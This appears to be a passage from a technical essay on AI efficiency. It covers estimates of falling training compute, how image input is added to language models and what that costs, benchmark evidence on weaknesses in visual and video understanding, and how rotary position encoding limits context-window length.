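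MIRI estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year, which is within this range. MIRI combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of several tests. For each level of ability, it fitted a line through the models that had set a new record for using the least compute. The upper figure, 60, is an average of the rates given by these lines, with weights chosen by judgement, and 16 is the median. MIRI forecast a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure would be between 2 and 200.

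Critics objected that the method's estimates range from about 2 times a year to about 30,000, depending on the level of ability. A single inefficient model at the start of a line, or a very efficient one at the end, can make the line much steeper. Later models may also have been trained for the tests, and reasoning models use more compute for each answer, which isn't counted as training compute. These are good reasons to distrust the exact figure, though the estimate was still high after MIRI removed some of the most suspect models. The training compute needed to catch up probably falls by much more than a factor of 3 each year.

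Distillation helps explain why, because neither estimate counts the compute used to train a small model's teacher. A developer who is catching up also knows which methods have worked, while one trying to set a new record has neither advantage because no existing model can do the task. The claim that models are easy to improve once they exist is therefore strongest when it means reproducing their abilities with less compute.

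### What a decisive test would need

The methods answer different questions:

| Method | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Replace one component at a time | Whether a particular change saves compute with the data held fixed | The saving may differ at other sizes or in combination |
| Train old and new methods at several sizes | Whether the saving grows or shrinks over the range tested | Forecasts beyond that range depend on small differences in the curves |
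| Compare released models statistically | How strongly ability goes with compute across real products | Budgets are often uncertain, and better methods tend to arrive with larger budgets |
| Track the cheapest model to reach a score | How quickly catching up gets cheaper | The teacher's compute is missing, and the result says little about new records |

To settle how savings change at large scale, a developer would have to train an older transformer recipe and a current one on the same data, with compute budgets from about 10²⁰ to at least 10²³ operations. Both recipes would need careful tuning at each budget. The developer could then calculate the gain at each budget in both hours and operations, and repeat the comparison after identical post-training. If the gain grew steadily with scale, large developers could save more than small experiments suggest. If it fell towards 1, many of the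 savings in the speedrun would help them little.

Companies that train frontier models could afford such a test. At the chip price and efficiency of nanochat's January run, repeating GPT-3's 3.1 × 10²³ operations would cost about half a million dollars, though tuning would require many more runs. These companies may already have done something similar, since they need to know which methods to use in their next model, but they have little reason to share the results with competitors.

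## How images are added to a text model, and what it costs

The resources needed to add image input can be expressed as a share of those used to train the language model, though compute-equivalent gain doesn't apply. In the projects below, that share ranges from about 0.1 percent to about 100 percent, depending on what the developer wants the model to do and which resources are counted.

### From pixels to tokens

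The standard method joins two existing networks. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built a simple early example, LLaVA, in *Visual Instruction Tuning*. Its vision encoder, the network that turns an image into a list of vectors, came from OpenAI's CLIP. Its language model was Vicuna, a version of Meta's LLaMA tuned for conversation.

The encoder cuts a 224 × 224 pixel picture into squares of 14 × 14 pixels, which gives 16 × 16 = 256 patches. The encoder is a transformer in which each patch can draw information from all the others, not only earlier ones.

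These vectors have the wrong length for the language model, and their numbers mean something different. A connector, a small trained network, converts them. In LLaVA it is a single matrix:

H = W × Z

Z holds the encoder's vectors, W the connector's parameters, and H the converted vectors, which have the same length as the language model's word vectors. In the 7-billion-parameter version, W has 1,024 × 4,096 entries, or about 4 million. The language model receives the converted vectors alongside those for the user's question and answers as it would for text alone.

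Liu and colleagues trained the model in two stages. In the first, they froze the encoder and the language model and trained only W, using 595,000 pictures with captions. They asked the model for a brief description of each picture and adjusted W to make the real caption more probable.

In the second stage they trained W and the language model together on 158,000 examples of questions and answers about pictures. No large collection of such examples existed, so they had a text-only version of GPT-4 write them from human-written captions and the coordinates of the objects in each picture. For example, given five captions and a list of objects for a picture of a parking garage, GPT-4 wrote a question about what challenges the people there faced and answered that they had to fit all their luggage into the car. This is a form of distillation from a much more expensive model than LLaVA.

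### A tenth of a percent, and what it leaves out

The first stage took up to 4 hours on eight A100 chips and the second up to 10, for a total of at most 112 chip-hours. Meta reported about 135,000 A100-hours for training the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA. Adding image input therefore took about 0.1 percent as much chip time.

Six months later, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, which took only a little more computing to train. It used a two-layer connector and larger pictures, with 576 patches each, and was trained on 558,000 examples in the first stage and 665,000 in the second. Training took about 26 hours on eight A100s, or 208 chip-hours.

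Some other models were trained on far more data. Qwen-VL, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was trained on 1.4 billion image-text pairs before its final tuning. When built on language models of about the same size, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL scored almost the same on a standard test of questions about photographs, at 78.5 and 78.8 percent. Qwen-VL did better on questions that required reading text in the picture, scoring 63.8 percent to LLaVA-1.5's 58.2. It also used larger pictures, which may explain part of that gap.

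Some of LLaVA's early weakness had little to do with vision. It tended to answer "yes" to yes-or-no questions because its training data contained few short answers. On one perception test, adding a set of short questions and answers to that data raised its score from 810 to 1,197, and telling the model what form of answer to give raised it to 1,324. The better connector then added only 31 points.

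The low figures for adding images leave out the compute used to train the vision encoder. OpenAI reported training the largest of CLIP's vision transformers for 12 days on 256 V100 chips, or about 74,000 chip-hours. The V100 is slower than the A100, but even if three V100s do only as much work as one A100, this training took the equivalent of about 25,000 A100-hours. That is more than 200 times as much as LLaVA's own training and nearly a fifth as much as LLaMA's.

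OpenAI had released the encoder for anyone to use, so Liu and colleagues didn't have to train their own. For a team that can download both the encoder and the language model, 0.1 percent is a fair estimate of the added compute, but it is much too low as an estimate of the compute it took to create the ability in the first place.

### Why so little training can be enough

The simplest explanation is that each network has already learned most of what it needs, and the new training mainly connects them. CLIP had learned to match pictures with their captions, so its vectors already reflected what people mention when they describe a picture. LLaVA could name Elon Musk in a photograph even though he never appeared in the images used to train it. It could do this only because the networks it was built from had already learned to connect his face with his name.

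Experiments with frozen language models support this explanation. *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (2021) trained a vision encoder while leaving the language model unchanged. Training passed the error in the model's caption predictions back through the model to the encoder, which learned to produce vectors that the model could already use. The system could learn new visual tasks from a few examples in the prompt, but it performed far worse than systems trained on the full data for each task.

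*Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (2022) describes a stricter test. The researchers froze the image encoder and the language model, and used captions to train only a single linear layer between them. They hypothesized that the two networks represent concepts in the same way, apart from a linear transformation. If an encoder places images of dogs near those of wolves and far from those of boats, and a language model does the same with the words, one matrix might be enough to align the two representations.

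One matrix was enough to produce captions and answers competitive with those of a system that had also tuned its encoder. The results depended on the encoder. An encoder trained without any language could convey properties such as an animal's size, but was worse at conveying which animal it was. The hypothesis therefore holds only in part, and some of the success of systems like LLaVA comes from the language already used to train CLIP.

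Text can also prepare a language model for vision. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) separates two kinds of visual ability that models acquire before seeing any images. Visual reasoning comes mostly from code, mathematics and academic writing, and keeps improving as the model reads more of them. Descriptions of how things look also matter, but adding more of them soon stops helping. The researchers used these findings to choose a mix of text, which they tested in a trillion-token pretraining run.

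This helps explain why a better language model can make a better vision model even with the same encoder. When Liu and colleagues replaced LLaVA-1.5's 7-billion-parameter language model with one of 13 billion, its score on a test of conversation about pictures rose from 31.1 to 36.1, the largest gain on that test from any change they tried. But a better language model can't recover details that the encoder has discarded, so upgrading the language model improves reasoning about a picture more reliably than perception.

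### Flamingo's extra attention layers

DeepMind's *Flamingo* (2022) connects the two networks differently. A small transformer called the Perceiver Resampler condenses the encoder's output to a fixed number of vectors, however large the picture is. These vectors feed into new layers that DeepMind inserted between those of a frozen language model, rather than joining the text sequence. In the new layers, each text token can draw information from the picture through a process called cross-attention.

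As *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains, a gate controls how much the picture affects each token:

new vector = old vector + tanh(α) × information from the picture

Training sets the value of α. When α is 0, tanh(α) is also 0 and the picture has no effect, so training can start from the original language model and gradually add visual information. A similar gate controls a new feed-forward block that follows.

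This design protects text ability completely, because a developer can switch off the new layers and get back the original model. Pictures also take up no space in the text sequence. But the developer has to add and train new layers throughout the network, which is much more work than training a matrix with a few million entries, and the frozen language model can't adapt to visual tasks. Most leading open models now use connectors and train the language model as well.

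### What developers spend now

The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a recent model from Alibaba with the same three parts as LLaVA. Its encoder starts from Google's SigLIP-2, and its connector merges each 2-by-2 block of patches into one token to keep the sequence short. The model also adds vectors from three different depths of the encoder to the first three layers of the language model, to give it another source of fine visual detail.

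Alibaba first trained only the connector, as in LLaVA, but on 67 billion tokens. All of LLaVA-1.5's pictures together came to about 0.7 billion. Alibaba then trained the whole model on about 1 trillion tokens, on another trillion with longer inputs, and on 100 billion with inputs of up to 262,144 tokens. The stages total about 2.2 trillion tokens, which is about 6 percent of the roughly 36 trillion on which Alibaba says it pretrained the underlying Qwen3 language models.

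Moonshot used even more training for its model, according to *Kimi K2.5* (2026). After pretraining the language model, Kimi K2, on 15 trillion text tokens, Moonshot attached an encoder based on SigLIP and trained on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images.

| Model | Added training | Share of the language model's own training |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA (2023) | At most 112 A100-hours | About 0.1% |
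| LLaVA-1.5 (2023) | About 208 A100-hours | Under 0.2%, compared with the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA |
| Qwen3-VL (2025) | About 2.2 trillion tokens, some of them text only | About 6% |
| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | About 15 trillion tokens, including text | About 100% |

The last figure is higher than the computation needed to add vision, because it includes training on extra text that would have improved the model anyway. In Moonshot's comparison of training mixes, the best one had 10 percent visual tokens. If K2.5 used the same proportion, about 1.5 trillion of its added training tokens were visual. The language model uses 32 billion parameters on each token, so by the rule of six, training on them took about 2.9 × 10²³ operations. That is a tenth of the computation for the added training, and nearly as much as all of GPT-3's training took.

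An outside researcher's notes on the model, also titled *Kimi K2.5*, put the encoder at about 425 million parameters, while the language model has 1.04 trillion.

Developers spend much more than they did in 2023 mainly because they want the models to do more. Alibaba made about 30 million training examples so that its new model could read 29 more languages in pictures than its previous one. It also collected 3 million PDFs from the web, created questions that span many pages, and included long videos. More data of the same kind would probably have helped less. Liu and colleagues found that they could randomly drop up to 75 percent of LLaVA-1.5's training mix without significantly reducing performance.

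Much of the new data came from older vision models. Alibaba used its previous generation, Qwen2.5-VL, to write more detailed captions, correct text labels and convert pages into structured documents. The 6 percent doesn't include building those models or running them over millions of pictures. A team without a good vision model of its own would have to use someone else's or pay people to do this work.

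### Does adding vision late make a worse model?

A developer who adds vision to a finished language model joins networks that were trained separately for different purposes, which might leave the model worse at combining images with text. A native multimodal model is instead trained on both together, from the start or from early in pretraining. *More Than Seeing* (2026) describes a version in which developers turn image patches into vectors, mix them with text tokens, and train a single network from scratch to predict the next token, calculating the loss only on the text.

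Shukor, Fini and colleagues trained 457 models to compare two designs in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025). In early fusion, a single linear layer turns raw image patches into vectors, and the main transformer does all further processing. In late fusion, a separate encoder processes the image before the main transformer does. The models had between 300 million and 4 billion parameters. The usual training mix was 45 percent captioned images, 45 percent documents with pictures in them, and 10 percent plain text.

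With the same compute, early fusion and late fusion reached almost the same loss. Early fusion did slightly better in small models, and it trained faster and used less memory. In both designs, loss was roughly proportional to compute^(−0.049). When Shukor and colleagues tuned 1.5-billion-parameter models to answer questions about pictures, early fusion averaged 47.6 percent and late fusion averaged 46.8 percent.

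The comparison shows that a model doesn't need a separate encoder and that having one does little harm. Both designs learned everything from scratch, so it doesn't test adding vision to a finished model, though people sometimes take it as evidence against doing so. In a second, more relevant experiment, Shukor and colleagues took a text model with about a billion parameters, already trained on more than 2 trillion tokens, trained it further on images and text, and compared it with a model trained from scratch.

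The new model caught up on captions after fewer than 100 billion tokens, but it needed up to a trillion on documents with pictures and on plain text. Shukor and colleagues conclude that native training could be more efficient, since a trillion tokens is less than the 2 trillion used to train the text model. This is right for a developer who has neither model. For a developer who already has the text model, starting from it saves up to a trillion tokens. Their result therefore supports the claim that a finished model makes image input easier to add, at least at this size.

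Moonshot tested the timing more directly. It trained three models with the same total number of text and visual tokens but introduced the images at different points:

| When images were introduced | Visual share from then on | Visual knowledge | Visual reasoning | Reading text in images | Text knowledge | Text reasoning | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 25.8 | 43.8 | 65.7 | 45.5 | 58.5 | 24.8 |
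| Halfway through | 20% | 25.0 | 40.7 | 64.1 | 43.9 | 58.6 | 24.0 |
| After 80% of training | 50% | 24.2 | 39.0 | 61.5 | 43.1 | 57.8 | 24.0 |

Introducing images late lowered every score, by 4.8 points for visual reasoning and 4.2 for reading text in images, but by less than a point for text reasoning and code. This is fairly good evidence that adding images late is less effective for a given number of tokens. But images also made up a much larger share of the late model's data once they were introduced, so the test can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of that larger share.

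Moonshot calls K2.5 a native multimodal model and says it favours introducing images early. Yet it built K2.5 on a language model that had already trained on 15 trillion text tokens, so it added images about halfway through the combined training. Moonshot evidently valued reusing an expensive model more than the few points it might have gained by starting again.

Late training may also be too short. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) trained models from scratch on text and images and found that vision needs far more data than language for the same compute budget. A brief final stage can teach a model to use what its encoder already extracts, but it probably won't include enough images to teach the model much more about the visual world. The experiments also covered generating images, which most models of LLaVA's type can't do, so the balance between image and text data may be different for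 those models.

### What happens to text ability

Training a text model on images can weaken its earlier abilities, as other further training can. Training on image data alone badly damaged the language ability of DeepSeek-VL, an open model from 2024. Its developers concluded that at least 70 percent of the training mix had to be text.

Alibaba also mixed plain text into the main stages of Qwen3-VL's training and increased the share of text when it lengthened the inputs. It changed the weight of each example to one based on the square root of its length, so an example with 100 times as many tokens counts about 10 times as much. This is a compromise between counting every example equally, which gives a long document no more influence than a one-word answer, and counting every token equally, which lets long examples dominate.

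According to Alibaba, the largest Qwen3-VL does better than its text-only counterpart on most language tests. This shows that a developer can add vision without a general loss of text ability. But the images may not have caused the higher scores, because Qwen3-VL also had about 2 trillion tokens of extra training and more post-training.

Moonshot makes the stronger claim that reinforcement learning on visual tasks improved K2.5's performance on text. After this training, the model's scores rose on two text-only tests, from 84.7 to 86.4 percent on MMLU-Pro and from 84.3 to 86.4 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. But GPQA-Diamond has just 198 questions, so the gain there is about four more correct answers. Moonshot also doesn't compare this with the same amount of reinforcement learning on text, which might have helped as much or more. The results are therefore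 better evidence that visual training didn't harm text performance than that it improved it.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, measured the effect on text more carefully. They trained native models with different proportions of image data, fitted a curve to the loss on text, and estimated how much more compute each mix needed to match a text-only model. The estimate was 4.7 percent more compute with 1 token of image data for every 10 of text, 9.8 percent with 2, and 16.9 percent with 3.

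Adding images takes less extra compute than it would if image data taught the model nothing about text. If the text-only model takes 100 units of compute, the new model needs about 117 in the mix with the most images, with 90 for text and 27 for image data. The 27 units therefore replace about 10 units of text training. Some of that benefit may come from captions and other text that accompany the pictures.

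When trained on the same number of text tokens, models with and without image data also had similar average scores on 16 text tests, and the models with image data did better on spatial problems stated entirely in words. But these models were trained on at most 250 billion text tokens, a sixtieth as many as Kimi K2. The estimates also assume that the developer can choose the best model size for each mix of data. A developer who adds images to a finished model can't change its size, so its performance on text could suffer more than estimated.

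## What models with added vision can and cannot do, and why video is harder

LLaVA-1.5 did well on questions about photographs after very little added training, but its score doesn't show how much information the model got from the photographs. Bananas are usually yellow, so a model can often get their colour right without using the picture. To find out what a model gets from a picture, researchers ask questions that nobody could answer by guessing, test the vision encoder on its own, or remove the picture and see how far the score falls.

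### Simple shapes and missing pictures

*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) tested four leading models of the time on seven tasks involving simple shapes. The models had to say, for example, whether two circles overlapped, how many times two lines crossed, or which letter of a word had a red ring around it. Their average accuracy was 58 percent, compared with 24 percent for random guessing and the 100 percent the researchers expected of people. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 78 percent. The models had most trouble when shapes touched or lay close together, and some got nearly everything right when the shapes were farther apart.

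Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 94.7 percent on AI2D, a well-known test of science diagrams. But many of its questions don't require the diagram. In an experiment in *MMGist* (2026), five more recent models received only the text of the questions and still answered 66.7 percent correctly.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran a broader check. They gave Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 the questions from six widely used tests, including the video tests Video-MME and Video-MMMU, but left out the images without telling the models. On average, the models kept 70 to 80 percent of their normal scores, often by describing a picture that didn't exist and reasoning from the description. The researchers also trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on questions from a chest X-ray test. On new questions from the same test, it beat every leading model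 they tried and outscored radiologists by more than 10 percent on average.

The share of the score that models keep is partly an effect of multiple choice, because guessing earns some marks with or without a picture. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) corrects for this:

share kept = (score without image − chance) ÷ (score with image − chance)

Suppose a model scores 80 percent with the images and 60 percent without them on questions with four options. It appears to keep 75 percent of its score without the images, but random guessing alone would earn 25 percent. Subtracting that from both scores gives 35 ÷ 55, or 64 percent, which is still a lot. A model that could have answered without the picture may still use it when it has one, though. Asadi and colleagues' results show that these tests measure vision poorly, but they don't establish how good the models' vision is.

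*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer answer with a newer test of 522 questions about images and video clips, which models have to answer in their own words. The questions cover things people infer at a glance, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars, or why someone has stopped running after a bus. The best of 25 models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6 percent. Without the images and videos it scored only 6.6 percent, so most of its score depends on seeing them. People scored 93.1 percent. Reviewers had dropped every question they couldn't agree on, which raises the human score, so the gap might be smaller on questions picked at random.

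### Where the detail gets lost

A model can miss a visual detail because the encoder never recorded it, the connector lost it, or the language model didn't use it. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) looked for the cause by comparing each model with its own encoder.

In one task, a dot marks a point in a photograph, and four dots mark possible matches in a second photograph of the same scene. To test the encoder alone, the researchers took its vector for the patch under the first dot and chose the candidate with the most similar vector. They put the same problem to the full model as a question in words, then repeated the question with a blank image. One of the encoders they tested was DINOv2, which learned from images without any text. The full model was an existing one that joined DINOv2 to the language model Vicuna, with a connector trained on LLaVA-1.5's data. The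 results were (percent correct):

| Task | Encoder alone | Full model | Full model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say which of two objects is nearer | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Match a point in two photos of one scene | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 |
| Match similar parts of two objects or animals | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 |
| Match parts that have the same use | 41.1 | 15.5 | 15.4 |
| Find the picture of a different object | 59.8 | 31.5 | 31.1 |
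| Match the style of a painting | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 |

The full model did worse than its own encoder on every task, and on four of the six it did little or no better with the picture than with a blank image. When Fu and colleagues repeated the encoder's test on vectors taken after the connector and from inside the language model, most of the information was still there, although some was lost in the last layer. They also trained each component separately on 5,000 examples of each task, adjusting the same number of parameters each time. On most tasks, training the language model helped more than training the encoder or the connector.

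Other experiments also suggest that the problem is in the language model. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the vectors from two small open models' encoders, and it solved two of the shape tasks with at least 99.47 percent accuracy. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, improved several models' answers without training by highlighting the parts of the picture that the deeper layers had already picked out as relevant. Expectations learned from text can also override the picture. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) reports that when researchers altered well-known optical illusions so that the right answer changed, many models kept giving the old answer.

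The comparison with the encoder is a little unfair to the full model because the researchers knew which vectors to compare, while the model had to infer this from the question. The gap shows that the information was available, but the model may have needed more training in using it rather than a different design.

The image encoder discards some details before the language model receives its output. On the task of matching points in two photos of one scene, CLIP, the encoder in LLaVA, scored 53.2 percent on its own, compared with 81.9 for DINOv2. One likely reason is that CLIP learned from captions, which seldom say exactly where a small feature is. A language model can't recover details the encoder has discarded, but it can make up for some other weaknesses in the encoder's output. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*,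 limited how much context each image patch's vector carried, and the language model largely recovered the lost performance.

The evidence against the connector is mixed. In *Lost in Embeddings*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) checked whether pictures with similar vectors before the connector still had similar vectors after it. Roughly half of each picture's nearest neighbours changed in LLaVA and Idefics2, another open model, and nearly 90 percent changed in Qwen2.5-VL. LLaVA's vectors became less useful for finding other pictures of the same bird species, but Qwen2.5-VL's became much more useful, with a correct match among the top five results 26 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. Rearranging the vectors therefore doesn't necessarily lose anything important.

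A connector is more likely to lose information when it shortens the sequence. For a picture with 576 patches, LLaVA's connector produces 576 vectors, Qwen2.5-VL's produces 144 and Idefics2's only 64. The new vectors are longer than the old ones, but Idefics2's output contains only about 40 percent as many numbers as its input. The main models that Fu and colleagues tested were built much like LLaVA-1.5, whose connector keeps every vector, which may be why they found so little loss at that stage.

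For models built the cheap way, the best-supported explanation is that the language model fails to use the visual information it receives. Outsiders can't run the same tests on the leading commercial models because their developers don't release the encoders. Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers from recent models by type of mistake. They attributed 53 percent to perception, 41 percent to inferring something the picture doesn't show, and only 5 percent to faulty logic. But a wrong answer about which way a car is facing could mean either that the encoder missed the detail or that the language model ignored it.

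### What newer models have fixed

Most of the experiments on causes used small open models, and newer commercial models do much better on many visual tasks. On Guo and colleagues' test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.0 percent and GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 23.5 and Opus 5.5 scored 44.6. On *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), a collection of tasks that models tend to get wrong, scores in all three broad categories rose by 13 to 31 percentage points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 and from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

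Progress has been uneven. *BabyVision* (2026) contains 388 basic visual questions of a kind young children can solve. Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.7 percent on it, and adults scored 94.1 percent. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* breaks the results down by task. Gemini traced lines through crossings correctly 83.3 percent of the time, while most other models scored zero. The best model scored 20.5 percent at counting blocks in a three-dimensional stack, and people got every one right.

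Better scores on old tests can also hide remaining weaknesses. Several tests check whether a model answers from the picture when the picture conflicts with what the model would otherwise predict. Gemini 3.5 Flash scores between 60 and 90 percent on five older tests of this type but 22.3 percent on a new one, *SABRE* (2026). *SABRE* was built to find blind spots, so the low score shows that serious failures still exist but is weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would meet one.

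Longer reasoning has helped less with images than with mathematics. On the shape tasks of 2024, two early reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones. The models that Guo and colleagues tested wrote about 4,000 tokens of reasoning per question on average, and most still scored below 40 percent. If a model misreads the picture at the start, extra steps mostly build on the mistake.

### An hour of video is 921,600 tokens

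A video is a series of pictures, so a model that accepts images can accept video with almost no change. The difficulty is the quantity. At one frame a second and 256 tokens a frame:

3,600 frames × 256 tokens = 921,600 tokens per hour

A context window of 131,072 tokens, the size in OpenAI's gpt-oss models, would hold 512 of these frames, or about eight and a half minutes of video at one frame a second. At that rate, an hour of video has 3,600 times as many tokens as a single picture, so ordinary attention makes about 13 million times as many comparisons between tokens. Sampling one frame a second already leaves out most of the frames. At the common rate of 30 frames a second, an hour would take about 27.6 million tokens.

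Developers reduce the number of tokens by sampling frames or by using fewer tokens for each frame. Taking 64 evenly spaced frames from an hour of video gives the model one about every 56 seconds. That may be enough to tell a cooking programme from a football match, but a goal can happen entirely between two frames. Even when the model has frames from before and after an event, it has to infer the movement between them.

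Token compression keeps more frames of a video, with less detail in each. A connector that merges every 2-by-2 block of patches cuts 256 tokens to 64, so the hour takes 230,400 tokens and the same context window holds 2,048 frames. The merging loses fine detail, such as small print or the position of a hand. A developer with a fixed number of tokens has to choose between losing detail and losing frames before knowing whether the user will ask about a number plate, which requires sharp frames, or about who left the room first, which requires many frames.

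### How well models understand long video

*Video-MME-v2* (2026), the successor to Video-MME, shows how much the number of frames a model receives can matter. It has 800 videos, averaging 10.4 minutes, and four questions about each with eight possible answers. Alibaba's largest Qwen3.5 model scored 30.6 with 64 frames, or about one every 10 seconds, and 39.1 with 512. A few frames are clearly not enough for many of these questions, and a single frame would presumably do worse. But two smaller models in the same family scored slightly lower with the extra frames, so more frames help only if the model can find what matters in them.

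The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.4, compared with 90.7 for human experts. Both scores are lower than the share of questions answered correctly, which was 66.1 percent for Gemini and 94.9 percent for the experts, because the scoring uses two stricter rules. Under one, a model that answers N of a video's four questions correctly gets (N/4)² of the marks, so two right answers earn a quarter of the marks rather than half. Under the other, which applies to questions that build on each other, answers after the first mistake earn nothing.

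The squared formula produces much of the drop, though the designers take the lower figure as a sign that models lack consistency. If a model had a 66.1 percent chance of answering each question correctly, and success on one didn't affect its chances on the others, it would score about 49 on average under the formula. Simple accuracy measures the gap better, and by that measure it is still nearly 29 points.

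Gemini's score also depended heavily on sound, and its accuracy fell from 66.1 to 56.8 percent when it had only the frames. The experts could hear the videos, so their score is fairly compared only with Gemini's score with sound. Step-by-step reasoning tended to help more when models had subtitles or audio, and it made some models worse when they had only the frames. This fits the evidence from still images that models make better use of words than of pictures.

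Guessing from the text accounts for less of these scores than it did on the original Video-MME. In every pairing of model and test that Asadi and colleagues tried, including those with the original Video-MME, the model got more than half of its score without any visual input. The new version excludes questions that Gemini 3 Pro could answer without the videos.

Video remains harder than still images in the most recent results. Of the 25 models that Guo and colleagues tested, 23 scored lower on video than on images, and the average drop across all 25 was 7.3 points. GPT-6 Astra's scores of 55.6 percent on images and 51.1 percent on video understate the gap, because it got more of the video questions right without seeing anything. It scored 11.7 percent on those and 2.4 percent on the image questions, mostly by luck on questions with two possible answers. Seeing the images therefore added 53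 points, while seeing the videos added only 39. People did almost equally well on both, scoring 94.1 percent on images and 91.9 percent on video.

Questions about people's intentions and relationships were the hardest for 21 of the 25 models. Astra did best on questions about causes and consequences, scoring 58.2 percent. This is a little surprising, because LeCun's argument suggests that GPT-style models struggle mainly because they can't tell how a scene will unfold, which should make questions about causes and consequences their worst. The results are evidence against that explanation, but Astra is still far behind people on both kinds of question.

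### Distance, direction and size

Spatial reasoning is a good test of whether targeted training can supply a missing ability. The usual measure is VSI-Bench, which *Spatial Understanding from Videos* (2025) describes as more than 5,000 questions about 288 videos of indoor scenes. Models have to count objects, estimate distances and room sizes, plan routes, and give the order in which things appeared.

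A model can guess the answers to some of these questions too, because it may have learned from text that a desk is usually about 1.5 metres wide. Researchers therefore made a debiased version. According to *ReTAC* (2026), they filtered the questions manually to reduce how many a model could answer without the video, and kept 2,362.

Training on spatial examples raises scores on both versions. *SIMS-V* (2025) used videos from simulated rooms, where every distance is known exactly, and improved two 7-billion-parameter models by 7.7 and 5.4 points on the debiased test. The better of the two still reached only 38.4 percent. *Ouroboros-Spatial* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model scored 63.3 on the original test and 57.0 on the debiased one, and that even the second score is higher than the best commercial models' scores on the original test. Its 4-billion-parameter model did almost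 as well, so for this ability the right data seems to matter much more than size.

How far such training carries over is less certain. *SIMS-V* designed its examples around the tasks in VSI-Bench, and a model can become good at those eight kinds of question without gaining a general sense of space. *Cambrian-S* (2025) describes a family of models that did well on VSI-Bench's short clips, lost about 8 percent on the debiased version, and did poorly when they had to keep track of space through continuous video.

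Giving models accurate depth information also helps. In *Reasoning in Space via Grounding in the World* (2025), a model given this information averaged over 70 on VSI-Bench, nearly 10 points above the previous best. This suggests that models struggle partly because they have trouble estimating distances from flat images, a problem that a robot with a depth sensor could avoid. Models that have only the picture still do much worse than people. On Guo and colleagues' questions about physical space, Astra scored 53.6 percent and people scored 94.9 percent.

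### Which abilities were cheap

With an existing image encoder and language model, it took little extra data and training to get a model to name objects, describe scenes and answer everyday questions about photographs, as LLaVA showed. The tests that removed the images don't overturn this result, because a model can't describe an unfamiliar photograph correctly by guessing. Reading documents and text in many languages took far more data and training, as with Qwen3-VL. Estimating distances and sizes also needed purpose-made data, although small models could learn from it.

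Models still can't reliably judge fine geometry, follow events through a long video, or infer what people in a scene are doing and why. Some of these abilities may take little training to add, because the encoder often holds information that the language model doesn't use, and Fu and colleagues improved the model's use of that information with only 5,000 examples of a task. But they trained for each task separately, and nobody has shown that a similarly small amount of training can teach a model to use whatever visual detail a new question requires. With long video, the detail may be lost before it reaches the language model.

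## How a context window is lengthened, and what it costs

An hour of video at one frame a second comes to 921,600 tokens, 450 times GPT-3's context window. Advertised windows have grown by slightly more than that since GPT-3, which accepted 2,048 tokens in 2020. Meta's first LLaMA models had the same limit in 2023. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o accepted 128,000 tokens and its reasoning model o1 accepted 200,000. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL reached 262,144 in 2025, and DeepSeek's V4 models reached 1 million in 2026.

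Lengthening a context window raises two problems. A model hasn't learned to handle positions beyond those in its training, and the computing and memory it needs grow with the length of the input. Developers can deal with the first problem in a finished model, usually with a small amount of extra training. Most of the best remedies for the second change the attention layers, so they are easier to build into the next model.

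### How a model tells where a token is

In each attention layer, the network computes a query, a key and a value for every token. The score between two tokens is the dot product of one token's query and the other's key, found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The values carry the information that attention then mixes. This calculation doesn't take into account whether the earlier token was 2 places back or 2,000, so position has to be represented some other way.

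Many current models use rotary position encoding, which Su and colleagues introduced in 2021. It takes the numbers in each query and key two at a time, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and turns the point around the centre by an angle that depends on the token's position:

angle = position × 10,000^(−2j/d)

Here d is the number of entries in the vector and j is the number of the pair, counting from 0. Once the query at position m and the key at position n have been turned, position affects their score only through the distance m − n. A model that learns how a word relates to the one before it can therefore use what it learned anywhere in a text.

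The pairs turn at very different speeds. LLaMA's vectors have 128 numbers, or 64 pairs. The fastest pair completes a turn about every 6 tokens, and the slowest about every 54,000. Over LLaMA's 2,048-token window, the slowest pair turns only about 14 degrees. Over 4,096 tokens it turns 27 degrees, reaching angles the model was never trained on.

In *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) measured the loss of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on passages from books. The loss rose from about 2.0 at 2,048 tokens to above 6.9 at 4,096, which is comparable to that of an untrained network. To see why, they fitted the attention-score formula to random values between −1 and 1 at distances up to 2,048. Beyond that range, the fitted curve rose above 8,000. A score that large can take nearly all the attention weight, regardless of the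 tokens' content.

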